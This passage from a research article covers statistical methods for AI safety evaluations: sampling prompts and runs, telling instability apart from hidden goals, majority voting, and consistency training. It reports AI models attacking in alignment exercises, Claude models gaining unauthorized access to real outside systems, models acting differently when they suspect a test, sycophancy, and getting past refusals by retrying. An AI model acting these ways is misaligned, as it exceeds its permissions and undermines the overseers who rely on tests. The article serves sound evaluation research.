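
These averages don't show whether a model is more like A or B. Mythos 5 might attack in 60 percent of runs of every exercise, or it might always attack in 60 of the exercises and never in the rest. The researchers ran each exercise five times with Mythos 5, which is enough to tell these extremes apart. If the model had a 60 percent chance of attacking in every exercise, all five runs would agree in only about 9 percent of the exercises.

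The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning was also much more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2 percent of runs. The improvement could come from better training or from a policy of behaving well when the situation looks like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment.

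A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. If it thinks someone is checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test would then underestimate the danger. But it may also attack more freely because it thinks its targets are simulated, which would make the test overestimate the danger. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent result is hard to interpret. The model was right about the simulation, but its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

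A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation could still be dangerous, because models sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found such reasoning in 0.76 percent of the company's internal use of a model.

A model can also recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. For the safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored how far awareness of a test shaped the model's choices. The score was high enough to connect awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the report gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. An experiment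 that removed or reversed the awareness would measure the change directly.

Another approach is to make the test hard to recognize. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would then have little evidence that it is being tested, though it could still act on a wrong guess.

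### When noise is dangerous

AISI defines alignment as "whether an AI model reliably acts as intended". By that standard, model A is misaligned even if its 10 percent is pure chance, because it doesn't act reliably. Someone who uses "misaligned" only for a model with the wrong aims would say instead that A has a reliability problem. The harm from each bad run is the same under either definition.

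Rare failures add up when many people use a model. A model that misbehaves on one in a million requests will misbehave a thousand times a day if it receives a billion requests a day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, that found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. Claude's instructions in those exercises wrongly stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, which may explain part of its behaviour.

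Noise also helps anyone willing to retry. If a model refuses the lock request 70 percent of the time, the chance that it explains the method at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 97 percent. Someone who repeats a single framing with model A has a 65 percent chance of success within ten attempts. With model B, repeating one framing works only if it is the bad one, but trying each of the ten framings once is certain to work.

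None of this shows that an unstable model has a hidden goal. A model can flip because of a label, an ambiguous case or chance differences in a few tokens, and even sinister reasoning may have little effect on the outcome. In the staged blackmail scenario, removing sentences about self-preservation hardly changed what the models did. Misalignment doesn't require instability either. In the replays with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked every time.

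A hidden goal should produce a more specific pattern than a high flip rate. The misbehaviour should tend toward the same outcome, and the model should look for another method when one is blocked. A model's reasons for holding back are also evidence. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the 100 exercises, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. Removing the obstacle would therefore probably change Mythos 5's verdict but not Opus 5's. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 is probably trying to complete its assigned task, which is not a hidden goal.

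### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The experiments could be combined on the lock request. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of the time when the prompt mentions a safety review and 40 percent of the time when it doesn't. Running each prompt many times would first establish that the difference is larger than sampling noise. The 40 percent refusal rate could still mean that the case is close, but a close case alone wouldn't explain why mentioning a review pushes the verdict so strongly toward refusal.

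Reversing the answer words and labels would then test for response-form bias. If the difference remains, the mention of a review may have given the model information, such as that the person asking works on safety. To test this, researchers could state that person's identity and purpose in both prompts. If the refusal rates converge, the model was responding to the information, but if they stay apart, the mention of a review itself is probably acting as a cue.

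The strongest test would train the model to believe something different about what the reviewer wants. If a model refuses because it considers the request harmful, it should refuse at about the same rate when it believes that the reviewer rewards answers. A model that is trying to please the reviewer should switch to answering. Researchers would need to check that the model accepted the new belief, since unchanged behaviour could mean that the training failed. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall the training documents when asked but often didn't use them in other tasks.

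A model that misbehaves deliberately but at random would look like model A in all of these experiments. To detect it, researchers would have to examine the bad runs and see whether they serve a common purpose or go wrong in unrelated ways.

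## How should an evaluation sample reasoning routes?

The number of prompts and runs per prompt an evaluation needs depends on what the evaluators want to estimate. Evaluators commonly estimate four quantities, and each needs a different design. "Failure" here means any verdict the evaluators count as bad.

| Quantity | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate in use | Many different prompts, in the proportions in which people send them, with one or a few runs of each |
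| Failure rate for one prompt | Many runs of that prompt |
| Failure rate under the worst framing | The same prompts in several framings, then fresh runs of the framing that looked worst |
| Whether any route leads to failure | A deliberate search, in which testers adapt their prompts until the model fails |

A sampling design that suits one purpose can be almost useless for another. For example, a tester who finds a failure after a week of searching has shown that it exists, but not how often ordinary users will run into it.

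### More prompts or more runs?

Take an invented model that fails on 10 percent of runs overall. One prompt in seven makes it fail 70 percent of the time, and it never fails on the others. The variance in its failure rate from prompt to prompt is

σ²<sub>between</sub> = 1/7 × 0.7² − 0.1² = 0.06

and the average variance between runs of the same prompt is

σ²<sub>within</sub> = 1/7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.03

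If evaluators draw M prompts at random and run each one K times, the variance of the average they measure is

variance = (σ²<sub>between</sub> + σ²<sub>within</sub> / K) / M

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured average. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

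| Prompts (M) | Runs of each (K) | Total runs | Standard error for prompts in general | Standard error for these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Running every prompt 20 times lowers the standard error of an estimate for prompts in general by only a sixth, while using five times as many prompts more than halves it. A sample of 200 prompts should contain about 29 of the bad ones. If it happens to contain 35, rerunning the same prompts will not make the sample representative.

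But one run per prompt can't show which prompts are unstable, just as one run per framing couldn't distinguish models A and B. With two runs per prompt, the invented model will fail both times on 7 percent of prompts, while a model that failed 10 percent of the time on every prompt would fail both times on only 1 percent.

The last column of the table applies when the evaluators care only about the prompts in the test. The between-prompt variance then drops out, and reruns help a great deal. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

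Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs of each problem under each of two prompts. The most that unlimited reruns can narrow a confidence interval for new problems is

largest reduction = 1 − 1 / √(1 + σ²<sub>within</sub> / σ²<sub>between</sub>)

This came to 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent at most, compared with 18 percent for the invented model. Reruns had little variation to average out, because the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of problems. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, and they expect reruns to matter more at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty. In a safety test, the equivalent of those problems is borderline requests, which a model may refuse or answer.

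A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate prompt. For the invented model, this would count 200 prompts with 20 runs each as 4,000 independent observations and give a standard error of 0.5 points. The correct figure is 1.8 points for prompts in general and 0.3 for these prompts only. In the programming data, the same mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

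New prompts can cost far more than new runs, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

best K = √[(σ²<sub>within</sub> × cost of a prompt) / (σ²<sub>between</sub> × cost of a run)]

If a new prompt costs 50 times as much as a run, the best K for the invented model is √(0.5 × 50) = 5.

### Comparing two models or two framings

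Reruns are much more useful for comparisons. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic statistics at a time when few published scores came with error bars. If two models answer the same prompts, evaluators can subtract one score from the other prompt by prompt. The variance of the average difference is then

variance = (ω² + σ²<sub>A</sub> / K + σ²<sub>B</sub> / K) / M

where σ²<sub>A</sub> and σ²<sub>B</sub> are the two models' within-prompt variances, and ω² is the variance across prompts in the difference between their true failure rates. If both models find the same prompts hard, ω² is small. The formula works equally well for one model under two framings.

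Suppose both framings have the variances of the invented model, and the failure rates of individual prompts under the two framings have a correlation of 0.9. Then ω² = 2 × 0.06 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.012. These are the standard errors of the difference with 200 prompts per framing:

| Design | 1 run of each prompt | 20 runs of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each framing | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |
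| Same prompts for both framings | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |

Using the same prompts removes most of the variation between prompts. What remains is mainly variation between runs, which reruns can reduce.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found this pattern in real results from many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for a separate-samples comparison to be statistically significant. Either pairing the problems or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In paired comparisons, variation between runs was usually larger than variation between questions. This is compatible with the small benefit Zhou and colleagues found, because they measured each model's score separately. All of Wang's data come from tests with right answers, so the relative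 size of these two kinds of variation may be different for refusals or moral judgments.

Evaluators can also use Miller's formula to check in advance whether a test has enough questions. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a three-point difference four times out of five takes about 1,000 questions. With 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

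Several questions about one passage provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on one reading test tripled. Framings of the same request are also related, so the analysis should treat each request and its framings as one group. Ten framings of each of 100 requests would then count as 100 groups rather than 1,000 independent prompts.

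Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove variation between runs, unless people will use the model at that setting. If a model decides on the lock request with a single token, and refuses with probability 0.7 at its normal temperature, it will refuse every time at temperature 0. The test will then show no variation and miss the 30 percent of users who get an explanation. Lowering the temperature can also make the average less precise. If failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0 each rate becomes 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4.

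For models that answer without reasoning first, evaluators can read the probability of each answer directly, as Wasson and colleagues did, and don't need to rerun the model.

Later work mostly extends this approach. *Beyond the Singular*, by Zhang, Cai and Chen, uses a hierarchical model to estimate variation between prompts and between runs together. NIST applies a similar method to 22 models. The method gives narrower intervals than simple averages but needs more assumptions. It also separates two kinds of variation that an average hides. The models scored about 83 percent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to any one question varied more from run to run on the logic set, while differences between questions were larger on the table set.

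### Failures too rare to see

A clean test result is weak evidence when the number of runs is small. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

If 20 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 runs and no failures, that upper limit drops to about 1 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

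The sample determines which failure rate the limit applies to. If the lock request is run 300 times without a failure, the limit applies only to that request. Running 300 randomly chosen requests once each, also without a failure, limits the average rate across requests, but a few requests could still fail every time.

When some runs fail, evaluators can calculate an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the failure rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give the example of 75 failures on 150 prompts, which produces an interval of 41.7 to 58.3 percent. Common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items, and some papers test as few as 40. The interval assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test, so the real uncertainty is larger.

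The chance of at least one failure also grows with retries, as in the lock example. By the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, a failure rate of 1 percent gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a hundred independent attempts. An attack's success rate over many tries therefore cannot be compared with a rate for single tries, and Beyer and colleagues list confusing the two as a common fault in safety papers.

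The formula requires the failure rate of the particular prompt. Using the invented model's average of 10 percent gives a 65 percent chance of failure within ten attempts. But six in seven prompts never fail, so only about 14 percent will produce a failure, however often someone retries. Using the average this way always overstates the risk when failure rates differ between prompts.

Retries may also depend on one another. If someone asks again in the same conversation, the model reads its own earlier refusal before it answers. A service might return a stored response, or block an account after several harmful requests. At temperature 0, repeated runs may be nearly identical. In these cases, evaluators should test the whole sequence of attempts instead of calculating the risk from single runs. This takes many sequences because, as *Don’t Pass@𝑘* explains, estimates of the chance of at least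 one success in k attempts are very noisy when k is close to the total number of runs.

Looking for the worst framing creates the opposite problem, because the worst result in a test is partly bad luck. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time under each of 20 framings, and evaluators run each framing 20 times. There is a 59 percent chance that at least one framing will show a failure rate of 25 percent or more. Running that framing again would bring the estimate back toward 10 percent.

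### Running the same prompts many times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared light and heavy sampling on the same 90 prompts, using GPT-4o and three open models, none of them current. At temperature 0, the light test ran each prompt 3 times and the heavy test 100 times.

On the light test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. On the heavy test, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8 percent of the time and Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5 percent of the time. Broadwater concludes that light testing can hide large differences in how reliable models are.

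Extra runs can't explain that gap, because the expected average is the same for 3 runs as for 100. More runs only make the measured average more precise. The scoring rule gives half credit to a response that is harmless but doesn't clearly refuse. Under this rule, Gemma's results from the heavy test score about 0.88. The light test had 270 runs, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.978 is too large to be chance. The two tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the judge model scored the responses.

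A second paper from April 2026, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, uses the same method and models, so it isn't an independent replication. With only three runs per prompt, the average failure rate was 14.4 percent. There were no failures in 81.7 percent of the combinations of prompt and model, while some prompts failed all three times.

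Light testing misses prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt with a 5 percent failure rate has an 86 percent chance of passing three runs in a row, but less than a 1 percent chance of passing 100. As one would expect, every model in the February paper had fewer failure-free prompts on the heavy test than on the light one.

Both papers report that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, but the estimates are still imprecise at that point. For a prompt with a true failure rate of 10 percent, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points after 20 runs and 4.2 after 50. This many runs is enough to distinguish a prompt that fails occasionally from one that usually fails, but not a 5 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one.

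The definition of failure made a large difference too:

| What counts as a failure (temperature 0) | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Harmful answers and those without a clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| All of these and incoherent text | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Gemma fails about 2.5, 4 or 11 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, depending on how failure is defined. Temperature 0 is not always the safest setting. GPT-OSS-20B's overall failure rate fell from about 8 percent to 3 percent when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, and most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text.

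Running each prompt many times can be cheap when responses are short. Broadwater estimates that testing one model on 225 prompts costs about 6 cents with 3 runs per prompt and 95 cents with 50, including the judge. Long agent tasks cost far more per run.

### A sampling procedure

Suppose evaluators want to know how a model handles requests like the one about the lock, and whether the framing matters. They could start with a pilot of 100 requests, running each one three times unchanged. This measures the noise floor and roughly estimates the two variances. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for this. The noise floor can be high. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), where models listed uses for plastic bottles, differences between runs of the same prompt made up 11 to 34 percent of the total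 variance.

The main test should put the same requests into every framing. If several features vary, such as the answer words and their order, the evaluators should cross them, as Huang did with eight versions of each moral question. Adding requests can't make up for using only one framing. If failure rates vary between framings with variance σ²<sub>framing</sub>, and the evaluators divide M requests among F framings, then, leaving aside interactions,

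variance = σ²<sub>framing</sub> / F + (σ²<sub>between</sub> + σ²<sub>within</sub> / K) / M

Suppose the standard deviation between framings is 3 points. With the invented model's variances, 1,000 requests in one framing give a standard error of 3.1 points. Using 10,000 requests in that framing lowers it only to 3.0, while spreading 1,000 requests over five framings lowers it to 1.6.

Whether an evaluation should keep an unusual framing depends on what it is trying to measure. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine older open models with ten prompt wordings. One wording, which told the model to reply with only a single letter, sharply lowered every model's accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. *SCORE* left that wording out of its later analysis to avoid exaggerating the effect of wording. That is reasonable for estimating typical variation, but an evaluator looking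 for the worst framing would want to keep it.

The evaluators should then compare framings request by request. With 500 requests, each run twice in every framing, and the variances used above, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.6-point difference between two framings.

In Larsen's refusal data, a single run usually matched the majority label, so many prompts need only a few runs. Further runs are more informative for requests with mixed verdicts, so evaluators should run those 50 or 100 times. They should report these runs separately or weight them, because counting them all equally in the average would give the unstable requests too much influence.

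For open models, evaluators can then use prefix resampling to find the forking points. Suppose a model begins one line of reasoning 2 percent of the time, and half of the responses that follow it are failures. That path contributes 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 percent to the failure rate. Three hundred ordinary runs would contain about three such failures, too few for a good estimate. If the evaluators can read the 2 percent from the model's token probabilities, 100 continuations from that point would let them estimate the contribution as 1 percent, give or take 0.1 percentage points. They must weight the continuations by the 2 percent, or the path's contribution will look 50 times too high. This method also doesn't measure failures on paths they haven't found.

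An evaluation should also test its judge model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models classify 141 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 44 percent of the variance, while instruction wording made up less than 5 percent. Compared with using one judge and one set of instructions, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent but require nine times as many judgments. Using five sets of instructions and eight repeats would cut it by only another 3 percent and require 120 times as many judgments as the single-judge design.

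The responses were fixed and only the judges' instructions varied, so these shares don't show that wording matters little to the model under test. The 44 percent figure depends on the statistical method. Another method gives 87 percent, but both rank the sources of variance in the same order.

Several judges can still share the same mistakes, so people should check a sample by hand. Broadwater recommends concentrating on responses near the line between a safe answer and a missing refusal, where the judge's decision has most effect on the result. If the judge catches a share d of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good responses, then

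true failure rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

For example, if d is 90 percent, f is 2 percent and the measured rate is 2.9 percent, the true rate is about 1 percent, and two thirds of the flagged responses are false alarms. The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the hand-checked sample.

All of these runs should use the temperature, hidden instructions, tools and safety filters that real users will encounter. The mix of framings matters as well. If w<sub>f</sub> is the share of real requests that use framing f and p<sub>f</sub> is the failure rate under it, then

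average failure rate in use = Σ<sub>f</sub> w<sub>f</sub> × p<sub>f</sub>

Evaluators can therefore test every framing equally often and weight the results by the real proportions afterwards. If those proportions change, they can recalculate the average without repeating the test.

An evaluation should report the spread of results as well as the average. In the nine-model study by Nalbandyan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one test varied by only 2.3 points across five random seeds, but two runs gave the same answer to a question only 54 percent of the time. A useful report would give the share of requests that never, sometimes and always fail, the number of runs behind each figure, and the failure rate for each framing.

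A single cut-off can hide important differences among the transcripts below it. For example, the 43 percent figure for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10, as cheema notes. Scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and awareness that isn't connected to anything the model did. The 43 percent figure therefore can't show how often the model recognized a test and behaved as it otherwise would.

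Evaluators should also choose their settings before they see the results. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best one gained an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over five prompts and three judges cut this advantage by 46 percent.

### What evaluators and laboratories do now

Official guidance has begun to cover some of these steps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on draft voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective, and it proposes twelve measures of reliability. The researchers describe their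 findings as preliminary.

An international network of government AI institutes published its own guidance in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes adversarial testing and tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. For the extra difficulties of testing agents, such as their reliability and the design of the test environment, it refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's draft.

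UK AISI developed HiBayES, a statistical framework for results with several levels, such as repeated runs within questions and questions within subject areas. UK AISI argues that conventional methods ignore this structure and can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety tests. Anthropic uses such tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. According to the document, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The paper defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. A plain failure rate leaves out severity, so two models with the same rate could pose very different risks.

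OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes a combination of methods that correspond fairly well to different quantities. Fixed test sets measure known risks on chosen prompts. Monitoring internal use and simulating deployment come closer to measuring the average failure rate in use, if the monitor catches the failures and the simulation resembles real requests. Adversarial auditing searches for bad routes. Finding a failure proves that such a route exists, but the number of failures found depends on how hard the auditors looked.

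## Can voting or training make verdicts steadier?

Evaluators run a prompt many times to measure how often the verdict changes. Developers can get a steadier verdict by returning the most common one from those runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, now often called majority voting, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write 40 chains of thought for each question and kept the most frequent final answer. Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4 percent of a set of grade-school word problems this way, compared with 56.5 percent with a single response from greedy decoding.

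The vote counts only final answers, so it estimates which verdict the model is most likely to reach across all the reasoning it might write. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses to which the model assigned a higher probability (adjusted for length), but accuracy hardly changed.

Voting still helps some recent models, but it uses many more tokens. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) compared one chain of thought with a vote over 32 chains. With voting, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 68.7 to 80.1 percent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and from 55.2 to 62.1 percent on graduate-level science questions. Voting on the competition problems took 20.2 million tokens, compared with 0.6 million for a single chain.

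To reduce the computation needed for voting, Al-Khalili and colleagues generate the start of one chain, find the token where the model is least confident, and sample all 32 continuations from there. For Qwen3-8B, this used about 30 percent fewer tokens with similar accuracy. On the science questions, however, a DeepSeek model scored 62.1 percent with this method and 66.9 percent with ordinary voting. Any mistake in the opening carries into all the continuations. Similarly, *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues that when answers are read repeatedly from a single chain, their agreement shows only that one line of reasoning has not changed its conclusion.

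### What five votes do

Suppose each run has an independent probability p of reaching the wrong one of two verdicts. Five votes go wrong when at least three of the runs do:

P(wrong majority) = 10p<sup>3</sup>(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + 5p<sup>4</sup>(1 − p) + p<sup>5</sup>

| Chance of the wrong verdict in one run | After 5 votes | After 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | less than 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
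| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Voting makes the model's most common verdict even more common. If the model refuses the lock request 70 percent of the time, the majority verdict of five runs will be a refusal 84 percent of the time. Two such votes disagree 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for two single runs. Voting makes the verdict steadier, but it provides no evidence about whether refusing is right.

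With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. If a model is right 40 percent of the time, a vote over many samples will nearly always be right when its errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, but nearly always wrong when they all go to one wrong answer.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting does harm, using 198 graduate-level science questions and two small, older models. Compared with a single run, a vote among 64 runs lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Both models were wrong most of the time, so losses on many questions were to be expected. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama-3-8B, because the gains on other questions were larger. A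 strong majority was not a reliable sign of a right answer. Even on the questions where Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time.

Voting has little to correct on easy questions. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from voting level off early in modern models and sometimes reverse as votes are added. Voting is therefore most useful when the right answer is the model's most common one but the model is still far from certain to give it.

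### When wrong answers agree

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and sampled eight answers to each question in five tests. The measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σ<sub>a</sub> n<sub>a</sub>(n<sub>a</sub> − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

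Here n is the number of wrong answers and n<sub>a</sub> is the number of those that gave answer a. If four of six wrong answers match and the other two differ from those and from each other, C is 12/30, or 0.4. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on a mathematics test. The pattern also held when Althoubi used only questions that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning, so it doesn't merely reflect the model getting different questions wrong when it reasons.

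Voting is less likely to correct an error when many runs make the same one, but reasoning also reduces the number of errors. With reasoning, the share of questions that fewer than half of the runs got right fell from 37 to 14 percent. Althoubi also tested ways of giving confident answers more weight. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than a plain vote.

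Voting across different models has the same weakness when they share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. A second method can overrule the majority, but it may replace right answers as well as wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that overrides from another model can help a weaker one, but did not show that this works better than using the more accurate model alone.

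Voting over repeated runs of one prompt also cannot remove a response-form bias, because voting, like the averaging that Hägele and colleagues tested, leaves consistent errors in place. If a model always picks the first of two options, five runs with the options in the same order will produce a unanimous vote, but pooling equal numbers of votes from both orders would produce a tie.

### Refusals need a different rule

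For most factual questions, one wrong answer is about as bad as another, but wrongly answering a request and wrongly refusing one have different consequences. Answering a harmful request can injure someone, while refusing a harmless one usually wastes some of the user's time or denies them useful help. A developer may therefore prefer to refuse if any run refuses. Under this rule, the chance of refusal grows with the number of runs. The table applies the rule and majority voting to three invented requests.

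| Rule | Harmful request, refused in 90% of runs | Harmful request, refused in 30% of runs | Harmless request, refused in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | answered 10% of the time | answered 70% of the time | refused 10% of the time |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 84% | 0.9% |
| Refuse if any of five refuses | 0.001% | 17% | 41% |

Majority voting works well on the requests that the model usually handles correctly, but it makes errors more likely on the harmful request that the model usually answers. Refusing whenever any run refuses helps with that harmful request, but it also leads the model to refuse the harmless request four times as often as a single run does. Retries weaken this protection, because someone who sends that harmful request ten times, with five new runs each time, still has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

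*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested the stricter rule on seven different defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The defences' separate results, added together, implied that the full system would refuse 60 percent of one set of harmless prompts. It refused 83 percent, partly because some defences alter the prompt or its context and so cause refusals that no defence produces alone. The rule can therefore cause many refusals of harmless prompts, but this result doesn't show how many it would cause with repeated runs of one model, which don't interact in this way.

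Scoring a model calls for the opposite rule, because an attacker needs the model to comply only once. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) defines a strict refusal rate, which counts an attack as refused only if the model refuses in every sampled response.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes

Voting multiplies the computation needed for every request. Consistency training instead changes the model itself, by training it to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant addition as it would without it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

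In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, the model first answers a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. The researchers then add a cue, such as "I like answer A", and train the model to give its original response to the longer prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal representations, also called activations. It minimizes

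average over positions and layers of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h<sub>0</sub>(clean prompt)‖<sup>2</sup>

where h<sub>0</sub> stands for the original model's activations and h for those of the model in training. The average covers only the text after the cue, which is the same in both prompts.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with reasoning switched off. The first two rows come from training against sycophancy, and the last two come from separate training against jailbreaks.

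| Measure | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a wrong answer suggested by the user | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Answers general-knowledge questions correctly | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Answers harmful requests in jailbreak prompts | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training reduced sycophancy more in models that were more sycophantic to begin with. Gemma 3 27B resisted wrong suggestions 67.8 percent of the time before training and about 80 percent after either method.

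BCT nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks on this test, but the model also refused far more harmless requests. The size of that increase is uncertain because the harmless set had only 105 prompts. The training data may explain the extra refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model refused the clean request and answered the jailbreak, so every target response was a refusal. A model can learn to match those responses partly by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak. The researchers expect adding harmless examples to help.

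Later, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained a model on responses it wrote as training proceeded, using the same model with the contrasting prompt as the guide. Sycophancy fell from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent when the training used responses collected in advance.

### What the training teaches

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four methods, including BCT and ACT, on hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods reduced the influence of wrong hints. But on questions the models got wrong without a hint, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

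It is debatable whether this is a fault. The hints give no reasons, and a model that doesn't know the answer can't easily tell a good hint from a bad one. Before training, the models followed both kinds more than half the time on these questions. The loss would matter more if the models also learned to ignore users who give good reasons, but this experiment did not test that.

A clearer problem is that the effect depends on where the hint appears. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and a related method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints.

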